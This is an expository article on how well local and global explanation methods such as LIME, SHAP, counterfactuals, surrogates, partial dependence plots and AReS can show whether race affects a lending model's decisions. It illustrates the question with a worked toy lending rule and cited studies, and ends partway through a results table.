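# Local and global explanation of machine-learning models, and whether race can be certified never to be a cause of a decision

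## Background: a model's decisions, its inputs and its possible causes

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from past data how to turn inputs into an output. Lenders use these models to approve or refuse loans, employers use them in hiring, and some courts consult their risk scores at sentencing. The people affected often want an explanation, as do the organisations responsible for the decisions. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one particular input, such as one person's refused loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs. Both are relevant to whether race ever changes a model's decisions and whether anyone can establish this before the model is used, which are pressing questions under anti-discrimination law.

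### The model as a function

Work on this problem usually ignores almost everything about a model except its inputs and outputs. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) defines decision software as a function that takes a value for every input characteristic and returns true or false, such as "give loan" or "do not give loan". *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) treats a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) in the same way. It calls the inputs features, a complete set of their values an instance, and the output a decision. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) reduces decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks to a relation between inputs and outputs.

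The definition is a simplification. Incomes and ages are numbers, which Galhotra and colleagues sort into ranges, such as under 40 and over 40. Many models also produce a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off. A change of race might move the score by a few points without moving it across the cut-off, so that race affects the score but not the decision. A guarantee that race does not affect decisions is therefore weaker than a guarantee that it does not affect scores.

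A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. Law and policy, not the model, determine which characteristics are protected. For US lending, the list comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to cover sex and marital status and expanded in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the Act, gives the current list in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026): race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Darwiche and Hirth use a broader definition in their examples, where an applicant's postal code or wealthy hometown can also be protected.

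The CFPB's 2026 rule also narrows what the agency treats as discrimination under the Act. It removes Regulation B's long-standing "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could break the law because it fell disproportionately on a protected group. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association challenged the rule in federal court in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. If the rule stands, liability under the Act will depend on whether a lender treats someone differently because of race, which is much closer to a question about causes than to one about approval rates.

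### What an auditor can see

Black-box access only lets an auditor submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the inside of the model. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give examples of what this includes: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and the gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes). They put code, documentation and training data in a separate category, outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, though typically not the training data.

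*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, since queries are easy to repeat and the answers show how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Both can be right about race. An auditor needs two queries to find out whether race changed one person's result, but may need more queries than anyone could make to rule out an effect on every possible applicant. In that case, being able to read the model starts to matter.

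### Changing one input

Intervening on an input means setting one feature to a chosen value, keeping all the others unchanged, and running the model again. The idea comes from the study of causation through structural equations, each of which states how one variable is determined by others. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines it formally. Setting a variable X to the value x in a causal model M produces a new model, M<sub>X←x</sub>, which is identical to M except that the equation for X becomes X = x. One variable depends on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of all the remaining variables.

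Under this definition, reading a model's code does not by itself show whether race can be a cause of a decision. For example, a lender's program might approve anyone who has a good credit record and is "white or not white". Race appears in the rule, but changing an applicant's race could never change the decision.

A causal model of a decision model has only two levels, the features and the output they jointly determine. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses this structure, assuming that the features do not influence one another. According to the paper, this assumption is an approximation for tabular data, such as a loan application, and could give inaccurate results. This limitation matters for claims about people, because a person's race may have affected the income they report. It matters much less for the narrower question of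 what a program does with a form, because whoever runs the test can change the entry for race and leave the entry for income as it was.

If the decision changes after an intervention on one feature, that feature was a but-for cause of the decision. American courts use the same test. In *Bostock*, a 2020 case about sex discrimination at work, the Supreme Court wrote that courts applying it should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* quotes this passage and also covers *Comcast*, decided a few months earlier, in which the Court held that a plaintiff suing under Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 must show that race was a but-for cause of the injury.

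Nobody can rerun a human loan officer's decision. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), the task when a lender has turned down a Black applicant is to estimate what would have happened had the applicant been white. Social scientists approach the same problem with audit studies, experiments that *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) likens to randomised controlled trials. Software removes much of the guesswork because, as Galhotra and colleagues point out, a tester can run the program on a record, change the race in it, and see whether the output changes. What it would mean to change a person's race, rather than an entry in a record, is still disputed.

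### A lending example

Suppose that a lender's model has three inputs with two possible values each. The applicant's credit record is good or poor, their income is high or low, and they are white or not white. The lender approves a loan if the applicant has a good credit record and also either has a high income or is white. With G for a good record, H for a high income and W for white, the rule is

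approve = G ∧ (H ∨ W),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", including the case where both hold. Three two-valued inputs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different applications.

| Credit record | Income | Race | Decision | Decision if only race changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | White | Approve | Approve |
| Good | High | Not white | Approve | Approve |
| Good | Low | White | Approve | **Reject** |
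| Good | Low | Not white | Reject | **Approve** |
| Poor | High | White | Reject | Reject |
| Poor | High | Not white | Reject | Reject |
| Poor | Low | White | Reject | Reject |
| Poor | Low | Not white | Reject | Reject |

Race changes the outcome only for people with a good record and a low income. The lender approves them if they are white and rejects them if they are not, so race matters for 2 of the 8 possible inputs. Both inputs count because the approval and the rejection both depend on race. Galhotra and colleagues call this fraction, here 25%, the causal discrimination score. It is a share of possible inputs, which can be very different from the share of actual applicants. If 400 of a lender's 1,000 applicants had good records and low incomes, race would decide the outcome for 40% of them all.

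One decision can also have several but-for causes. The lender rejected the applicant with a good record and a low income, but would have approved them if their race had been different or their income had been higher; either change alone would have been enough. The lender could truthfully say that low income caused the rejection, even though race also caused it.

Another applicant, who is not white and has a poor record and a low income, is rejected. Reversing the decision would take a good record together with either a high income or a different race, so race alone is not a but-for cause. Chockler and Halpern use a broader definition of an actual cause, in which several features may change together if changing only some of them would not be enough. Under this definition, the poor record and race form a joint cause. Race can be part of such a joint cause only if changing race alone would change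 the decision for some other applicant in the table. Here it would do so for an applicant with a good record and a low income.

Race can also change what a decision depends on without changing the decision. The lender approves all applicants with a good record and a high income. But if their incomes fell, only the white applicants would still be approved.

This toy example puts race directly into the rule to make the logic easy to see. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars US lenders from asking about an applicant's race. Exceptions include legally required monitoring for home loans, and self-tests in which the lender tells applicants that they need not answer. A real lending model will therefore seldom have an input labelled "race" for a tester to change, and if race influences its decisions, it more likely does so through other inputs.

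### Did race decide this case, and could it decide any case?

Darwiche and Hirth distinguish a biased decision from a biased classifier, which can still make many unbiased decisions. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who have good grades and also either passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. A woman with good grades who passed the exam is admitted whatever her hometown, and that decision is unbiased because a man with the same record would also be admitted. Nancy has good grades but failed the exam and does not come from a rich hometown, so the college rejects her. It admits Scott, who differs from her only in being male, so the decision to reject Nancy is biased, and so is the classifier.

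Running the model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's race, shows whether race decided that case. If the two decisions differ, that one pair proves that race can matter, but showing that it never does requires accounting for every such pair. The lending table contains four pairs, and race changes the decision in only one of them, so an auditor who checked only the other three could wrongly conclude that race never matters. With 20 two-valued features, there are 1,048,576 inputs and half as many pairs. Galhotra and colleagues consider exhaustive testing infeasible for any nontrivial software.

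Past decisions are a poor substitute for the full set of possible inputs. If everyone who had ever applied to the example lender had a high income, its files would contain no case in which race made a difference, even though its rule would be unchanged. Galhotra and colleagues warn that a partial input domain, such as a bank's existing customers, can mask discrimination in this way.

Statistical summaries can also hide the effect of race on individual decisions. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) examined models that predict whether a person will reoffend. It switched each person's recorded race, held the other inputs constant and compared the new prediction with the old one. For a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees, the switch changed 208 predictions in one direction and 184 in the other among people in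 the protected group. The study then applied McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. The result was not significant (p = 0.236) because the two sets of changes nearly cancelled out. The test was suited to detecting an overall tilt, but the 392 changed predictions had already shown that race could decide individual cases.

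The applicant is most likely to ask whether race decided this case, and US law gives rejected borrowers some help. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In the running example, an accurate notice to the non-white applicant with a good record and a low income would have to list both race and income.

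Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know whether race could decide any case. At that point there may be no rejected applicants to give explanations to, and the people the model will assess have not yet applied. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) argue in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* that methods that tell a rejected person what to change to win approval can help people once a model is in use, but cannot tell decision makers whether the model is good enough to deploy.

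## Explaining one decision and describing the whole model

Many methods of explaining a model need only black-box access. Researchers call an explanation post-hoc, or after-the-fact, if it comes from probing a finished model. Some post-hoc explanations are local, meaning they explain one decision, and others are global, meaning they describe the whole model, sometimes by combining many local explanations. The best-known methods were not designed to establish that race never affects a decision, and each can omit race when explaining a model that uses it.

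### Fitting a simple model around one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a complicated model often behaves almost like a linear one, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, as long as the inputs stay close to a given case. To explain one output, LIME

1. creates variations of the input, for example by deleting random words from a document or greying out parts of an image;
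2. runs the model on each variation;
3. weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variation's distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance; and
4. fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a chosen number of features, K.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

LIME can expose a model's reliance on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A reviewer might likewise notice that a lending model relied on race, if race had a large enough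 coefficient for LIME to list it.

In the running example, it might not. If LIME gave all eight possible applications equal weight, the coefficients would be 3/4 for a good record, 1/4 for a high income and 1/4 for being white. With K = 2, the explanation would include the credit record and only one of the other two. Income and race are interchangeable in the lender's rule, so the model does not determine which of them the explanation includes.

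The choice of σ matters too. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) shows that local linear models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable. Its illustration, reproduced in Watson's *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), shows several straight lines that approximate one curve at the same point but over different ranges, and slope in very different directions. A user who picks another range therefore gets a different explanation of the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a feature can be important to the model as a whole without being important near a particular input. Even an accurate local explanation may therefore omit race.

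### Dividing the credit among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

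The calculation starts from the average output, when nothing is known about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. If v(S) is the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and F is the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature i is

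φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The decision to explain is the lender's approval of the white applicant with a good record and a high income. An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and we assume that the three features are independent and that each value is equally likely. The lender approves 3 of the 8 possible applications, so the expected output starts at 3/8. Learning only that the record is good raises it to 3/4. Learning only that the income is high, or only that the applicant is white, raises it to 1/2. The table shows the credit for each of the six orders.

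| Order in which features become known | Credit record | Income | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, income, race | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Record, race, income | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Income, record, race | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Income, race, record | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Race, record, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Race, income, record | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

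The three values add up to 5/8, the difference between the average output of 3/8 and this applicant's output of 1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit that has this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

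Race gets 1/12 of a point of credit even though changing this applicant's race would not change the decision. This SHAP value is calculated correctly, and reflects what race would have contributed if the lender had not yet known the applicant's income. A but-for test instead changes race while holding every other feature at its actual value. A non-zero SHAP value therefore does not prove that race decided the case.

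Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, regard the mismatch as a serious defect. One of their examples can be restated as a lending policy that approves existing customers if they have a high income and new customers if they are white. The policy rejects a white existing customer with a low income. Race plays no role in this decision, since the policy ignores it for existing customers. But if the features are independent and their values equally likely, race has a Shapley value of +1/8, because the averages include hypothetical new customers.

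Huang and Marques-Silva also found that features that matter to a decision can have a Shapley value of zero. This can happen even when race decides every case. Imagine a lender that considers race and three other yes-or-no features: a good record, a high income and a long residence. It approves white applicants only if the three answers are all the same, and other applicants only if they are not. Changing an applicant's race would reverse any decision this lender makes. Suppose it approves a white applicant with three yeses. Learning this applicant's race first or second lowers the expected output by 1/4, learning it third makes no difference, and learning it last raises the output by 1/2. Race's Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is 0, so SHAP attributes the approval entirely to the other three features. No sensible lender would write this policy, but a model trained on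 data can contain interactions that no one would have chosen to write.

With d features, calculating exact Shapley values requires considering 2<sup>d</sup> sets, so software usually estimates the values instead. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared estimates from the SHAP tool with exact values for models simple enough to allow it, the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

Whether race gets any credit can depend on how SHAP treats the features that are still unknown. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over the values those features tend to have given the known ones, but they often assume independence to simplify the calculation. Suppose a lender looks only at income, half the applicants are white, and 80% of white applicants and 40% of the others have high incomes. If the average accounts for the correlation between race and income, race has a Shapley value of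 0.1 for a white applicant with a high income, because race helps predict income. If the average treats the features as independent, race gets 0, which is correct for a model that never uses race.

### Finding the nearest application with a different result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as "if your income had been higher, we would have approved the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposes changing as little as possible. For an input x and a desired output y′, a computer searches for a new input x′ that minimises

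λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is small when the model's output f(x′) is close to the target, and the second when x′ is close to x. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d, the paper recommends dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature normally varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

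The paper applies the method to a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, it reports the nearest profile for which the network predicts an average grade. For both Black students, that profile was white and had a higher exam score. One of them would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28.0. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. The search at first produced impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0, so the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data.

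The paper concludes that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In the running example, income and race were both but-for causes when the lender rejected the non-white applicant with a good record. A method that returns only the nearest counterfactual will report one of them, depending on how the distance function compares a step in income with a change of race. The paper suggests offering several counterfactuals, which makes race more likely to appear but does not guarantee it.

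Some explanation methods are designed for recourse, meaning a change that a rejected person could make to get a favourable decision. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, require the protected attribute to stay the same, because nobody can act on advice to change it. The resulting explanations can therefore never include race, however heavily the model relies on it.

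### How much a local explanation reveals

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what someone learns from an explanation beyond the decision itself. Suppose a rejected applicant knows only what type of model the lender uses. The rejection rules out all models of that type that would have approved the application, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of decisions on other inputs that the rejection alone left open. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

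SHAP fails the test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can treat each tiny region of inputs differently. For any finite list of other applicants and any decisions about them, some tree makes those decisions and still gives the original applicant the same SHAP values. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative, because the tree does not have enough branches to fit every pattern.

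If a counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different decision, every input closer to the original must get the original decision. This can settle whether race decided the case. If changing race alone would have been a smaller step than the nearest counterfactual, it would not have changed the decision. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search for a close alternative without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The applicant then learns only the model's decision at one other point, and for deep trees or arbitrary continuous functions, they can infer nothing from it about the decisions at nearby points.

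Günther and colleagues prove that a method that is uninformative in this sense for one input remains uninformative for any finite number of inputs. With such a method, a regulator could read the explanations for every past applicant and still rule out no more patterns of future decisions than the past decisions alone rule out.

The theorems apply only to inputs that vary continuously and to conclusions that are certain rather than probable. SHAP is informative for functions that take one value in each cell of a finite grid, as long as the data cover the whole grid. The lending example, with its eight possible applications, is closer to this case. Günther and colleagues also accept that explanations can help with exploring data or debugging a model, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They recommend accompanying an explanation with information about the model, such as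 a limit on its complexity, so that a global fact the explanation does not itself supply helps make it reliable.

Different methods of explaining the same model can give different impressions of how it treats groups. Cavus and Yardimci generated 3,357 counterfactuals for credit and income models, using five datasets, three types of model and three search methods. They compared how much disadvantaged and advantaged groups, defined by sex, age or length of credit history, would have to change to get a different result. The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gap between groups, but the search method did (p = 0.014 for the size of the change). A method that looked for similar people among past approvals required larger changes from disadvantaged groups, while one that searched more freely among possible inputs produced a gap close to zero. An auditor who saw only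 one set of explanations could easily attribute to the model a disparity that came from the search method.

All of this assumes that whoever provides the explanation is acting in good faith. Someone who isn't can construct an after-the-fact explanation that conceals a model's dependence on race. Cavus and Yardimci acknowledge this risk, as do Günther and colleagues.

### Summarising the model in simple rules

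A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. An analyst then reads the surrogate instead of the original. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes a three-way trade-off between how well a surrogate fits, how easy it is to understand and how wide a range of inputs it covers. LIME covers only a narrow range of inputs, whereas a global surrogate covers them all and so must fit less well or be harder to understand, unless the original model was simple.

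For the example lender, an analyst might arrive at the surrogate rule "approve applicants with a good record and a high income". It is easy to understand and agrees with the lender on 7 of the 8 possible applications. It differs only for white applicants with a good record and a low income, whom the lender approves. The lender's preference for white applicants affects only this case, so the surrogate leaves that preference out. If only 1% of actual applicants were in this group, the surrogate would match 99% of the lender's decisions, and most people would call it an excellent summary.

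A surrogate's error rate still gives some information about race. If two applications differ only in race and the model decides them differently, a surrogate that ignores race treats both alike and gets one wrong. So if a race-blind surrogate is wrong on a share e of all possible inputs, race can matter for at most a share 2e. In the example, e is 1/8 and race matters for 2/8 of the inputs, the most that the error rate allows. Only agreement on every possible input would show that race never matters, and agreement on a sample of applicants shows much less.

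Counterfactuals can also describe a whole model. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) say in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers have paid far less attention to global counterfactuals than to local ones. One global type, which they call a global necessary reason, is a set of feature values that every input with a given outcome shares, so that the outcome is impossible without them. The example lender's approvals have exactly one global necessary reason, a good credit record. Its rejections have none, because no value is common to all of them. Both answers are exact, unlike the surrogate's, but race appears in neither, even though it decides some cases. Race is not necessary for approval because the lender also approves non-white applicants with high incomes.

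Amgoud and Cooper prove that the empty answer for rejections is unavoidable, because no method can always return a non-empty explanation made up only of values shared by every input with the same outcome. Rawal and Lakkaraju's summaries of recourse set out the changes that would help different groups of rejected applicants, which is a more flexible way to describe a whole model in rules.

### Averaging over applicants

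Partial dependence measures how a model's average output changes with one feature. To calculate it for race, an analyst takes a set of applications, changes the race in all of them to white and averages the model's outputs, then does the same with every applicant recorded as not white. In general, for a feature with value x<sub>S</sub> and N records whose other features are x<sub>C1</sub>, …, x<sub>CN</sub>, the partial dependence is

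(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> f(x<sub>S</sub>, x<sub>Ci</sub>).

For the example lender, if all combinations of credit record and income are equally common, the average is 1/2 for white applicants and 1/4 for everyone else. Partial dependence shows the effect of race here because race only ever shifts the decision in one direction.

A different lender shows what can go wrong. It approves an applicant when exactly one of "high income" and "white" is true.

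| Income | Decision if white | Decision if not white |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reject | Approve |
| Low | Approve | Reject |

If half the applicants have high incomes, the average approval rate is 50% whether everyone is recorded as white or as not white. The partial dependence plot is flat, although race decides every case, because white applicants' advantage at low incomes cancels their disadvantage at high ones. The result also depends on who applies. If 60% of applicants had high incomes, the averages would be 40% and 60%, and the same model would appear to favour non-white applicants.

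In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues demonstrated this cancellation with simulated data. They generated 1,000 observations in which one variable pushed the outcome down when a second variable was negative, and up with equal strength when the second was positive. They then trained a model that combines many small decision trees. The model learned the relationship, but its partial dependence plot made the variable appear to have no meaningful effect. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) still warns engineers that a flat partial dependence plot can hide opposite effects in equal portions of the data.

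As a remedy, Goldstein and colleagues propose plotting a separate line for each observation, which they call an individual conditional expectation, or ICE, plot. The partial dependence plot is the average of these lines. In their simulation, some lines rose and others fell. They found the same in a model of Boston house prices. On average, predicted prices hardly changed with the age of the homes in a neighbourhood, but they rose with age for some neighbourhoods and fell for others.

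For a feature with two values, each ICE line joins two outputs for the same record. Drawing the plot for race therefore means switching the race in every record, as the study of recidivism models did, and showing the results without averaging them. The plot would show every case in the data in which race changes the decision, but no cases outside the data.

### Pooling local explanations

LIME also has a global version. Because people have time to read only a few explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME selects a small set of cases. It scores each feature by how much weight it has in the explanations across the whole dataset, then picks cases whose explanations together cover the highest-scoring features. This avoids showing the reader the same few features repeatedly. But a feature that matters in only a handful of cases gets a low score, so if race seldom affects decisions, the cases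 in which it does may not be selected.

With SHAP, the usual approach is to average the absolute value of each feature's score over many people. Over the eight possible applications to the example lender, the averages are 3/8 for credit record, 1/8 for income and 1/8 for race. This approach also works for the lender that partial dependence failed to expose. Race has a SHAP value of +1/4 or −1/4 for each of that lender's applicants, so its average absolute value is 1/4, even though the signed values cancel out.

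People often then treat features with very small average SHAP values as irrelevant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can be wrong even when the average is exactly zero. They construct a function of two features that clearly depends on both, although one has a SHAP value of zero at every point where there could be data. This is possible because the SHAP calculation mixes feature values from different records, so it also uses the function's outputs for combinations that never occur in the data.

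Their solution is to average the SHAP values over those artificial combinations as well. In practice, an analyst can do this by shuffling each column separately, so that one person's income appears next to another person's credit record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect on any of these combinations if and only if its SHAP value is zero for all of them. This comes very close to what a guarantee about race would need. But checking it exactly requires calculating a SHAP value for every combination, which is at least as much work as changing the race in every possible application and comparing the decisions.

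With a sample, an analyst can establish only that the average is small, which gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model has d features and an output between 0 and 1, and the average SHAP value for race over the shuffled combinations is at most ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function that ignores race matches the model with an average squared error below d²ε. With 20 features, the bound is 400ε, which is useless unless ε is below 0.0025. Even a tiny bound would limit only the average error, so race could still have a large effect on a few inputs.

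Suppose a model has 20 two-valued features, one of them race, and race changes the decision in only one of the more than half a million pairs of applications that differ only in race. A surrogate that ignored race could match all but one of the model's possible decisions, and changing everyone's race from one value to the other would move the average approval rate by about 0.0002 of a percentage point. Global methods of this kind report averages or approximations, so race would hardly matter by these measures, even though it can change a decision. Ruling that out for a model requires covering every possible input.

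## Rawal and Lakkaraju's global summaries of recourse

Rawal and Lakkaraju argue that recourse for individuals cannot settle whether to release a model. Before launch, a lender could generate recourse for every rejected applicant in its test data, but simply combining the recommendations would not answer broader questions, such as how recourse differs between racial groups. When Rawal and Lakkaraju averaged individual recommendations within racial groups for a model they had deliberately biased, the averages were misleading.

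Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, AReS (actionable recourse summaries), searches for a short list of rules that describes recourse for the whole population, group by group. It needs only black-box access to the model and a set of records.

### Rules for groups of people

Each rule is a triple (q, c, c′). The condition q picks out a subgroup, c describes a person's current state, and c′ describes the state that should lead to approval. c and c′ must mention the same features and differ in at least one of them. Rules with the same q appear together under one heading, so Rawal and Lakkaraju call the list a two-level recourse set. Users can choose which features, such as race, define the subgroups, or let AReS find subgroups itself.

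To find someone's recourse, AReS looks for a rule whose q and c both match that person. If several rules match, which happened for only 0.5% to 1.5% of people in the experiments, it uses the one most likely to work. If none match, the summary contains no recourse for that person.

For the lender in the running example, which approves applicants with a good record who also have a high income or are white, an ideal summary by race would be:

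| Subgroup (q) | Current state (c) | New state (c′) | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Poor record | Good record | 1 |
| Not white | Poor record, high income | Good record, high income | 1 |
| Not white | Good record, low income | Good record, high income | 1 |
| Not white | Poor record, low income | Good record, high income | 2 |

These four rules cover all five rejected applications, and none requires more changes than necessary. Under them, a white applicant with a poor record and a low income needs one change, while anyone else with the same record and income needs two. The rules also reveal a pair of applications that differ only in race and get different decisions. According to the rule for white applicants, a good record is enough even with a low income, but the lender rejects non-white applicants with the same record and income. Anyone could confirm this difference by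 running the two applications.

Real summaries are harder to interpret. Rawal and Lakkaraju show one for a neural network that assesses loan applicants. Under one rule, unmarried women who do not own a house could get approved by marrying and buying a house. None of the rules for men involves marriage. US lending law prohibits discrimination by sex or marital status, so a compliance officer would want to investigate. But the rule does not prove that marriage mattered, because buying a house might have been enough. To settle the question, the officer would have to test the effect of changing marital status alone.

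### How AReS chooses the rules

AReS starts with an algorithm called Apriori, which lists every combination of feature values that occurs in at least a given share of the records. Rawal and Lakkaraju set this share, the support threshold, at 1%. AReS builds candidate rules from these combinations and scores a set of rules, R, on four quantities:

- incorrect recourse, the number of rejected people for whom a matching rule fails, added up over all the rules;
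- coverage, the number of rejected people who match at least one rule;
- feature cost, the total difficulty of changing the features that the rules change; and
- feature change, the total size of those changes, where moving to another category or to the next range of a number counts as 1.

It then looks for the set that maximises

λ<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(R) + λ<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub>(R) + λ<sub>3</sub>f<sub>3</sub>(R) + λ<sub>4</sub>f<sub>4</sub>(R).

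Here f<sub>2</sub> is coverage. The other three terms subtract incorrect recourse, feature cost and feature change from upper limits, so that a higher value is always better. For example, f<sub>1</sub> = U<sub>1</sub> − incorrect recourse, where U<sub>1</sub> is the number of rejected people multiplied by the maximum number of rules. The weights λ determine how much each term matters. Three constraints keep the summary readable. In the experiments, they limited it to 20 rules, 7 conditions per rule and 10 subgroups.

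Even experts would struggle to put a number on how hard it is to change one's income. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore suggest asking them to compare two features at a time and applying the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into scores. If p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that feature i is harder to change than feature j, the costs β satisfy

p<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>β<sub>j</sub></sup>).

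If 80% of experts thought income was harder to change than the number of bank accounts someone has, income's difficulty score would be ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher. But the experiments used random probabilities instead of experts' judgments.

Finding the best set of rules is computationally intractable in general, so AReS uses an approximate local search. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), who reimplemented the method, describe its steps in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*. The search starts with the single highest-scoring rule, then looks for improvements. When there are k constraints, each new rule can replace up to k existing ones. AReS runs this procedure k + 1 times and keeps the best result.

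### What the guarantee permits

The search comes with a mathematical guarantee because the objective has diminishing returns: a new rule adds no more to a long summary than it would to a shorter version of the same summary, since the longer one may already cover the same people. Rawal and Lakkaraju state that the result scores at least

1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

of the highest possible score, where δ is a positive number that can be very small. With three constraints, this is 1/(5.33 + δ), or just under 0.19.

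They use this to prove that, if the model offers some recourse to everyone, AReS gives incorrect recourse to at most a share 1 − ρ of rejected people, where ρ is the guaranteed fraction. With ρ at 0.19, the advice could be wrong for up to 81% of them. The proof also assumes that the summary has only one rule and that coverage and cost have no weight. With 20 rules, the same algebra allows about 16 incorrect recommendations per rejected person, so it doesn't limit the share of people who get bad advice.

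The guarantee on the overall score is also weak. An empty summary never gives incorrect advice, so it gets the full U<sub>1</sub>, which is 20 times the number of rejected people if the limit is 20 rules. Covering everyone would add only as many points as there are rejected people. If correctness and coverage have equal weight, an empty summary gets at least 20/21, or 95%, of the highest possible score. AReS would not return an empty summary in practice, but one would easily satisfy the guarantee, so the quality of a summary has to be measured. Ley and colleagues consider the formal guarantees "largely a misdirection of efforts", because an algorithm can be efficient in theory and still take far too long when there are a huge number of candidate rules.

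### Accuracy and cost on real data

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on three datasets: COMPAS (7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), and the records of 18,876 defendants in bail cases. They trained models on half of each dataset and used the other half both to build and to evaluate the summaries, so the results do not show how well the rules would work for new people.

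They compared AReS with methods that find recourse for individuals. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) introduced one of these, AR, which searches exhaustively for recourse in linear models. For other models, they applied AR to linear approximations, either produced by LIME (AR-LIME) or fitted to each cluster of similar people (AR-KMeans). Another method, FACE, looks for a feasible path from the person's current state to the new one. The table shows the percentage of rejected people for whom the advice worked, with the average cost in brackets.

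| Model | Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | AReS | 99.37% (2.83) | 78.23% (2.23) | 96.81% (2.45) |
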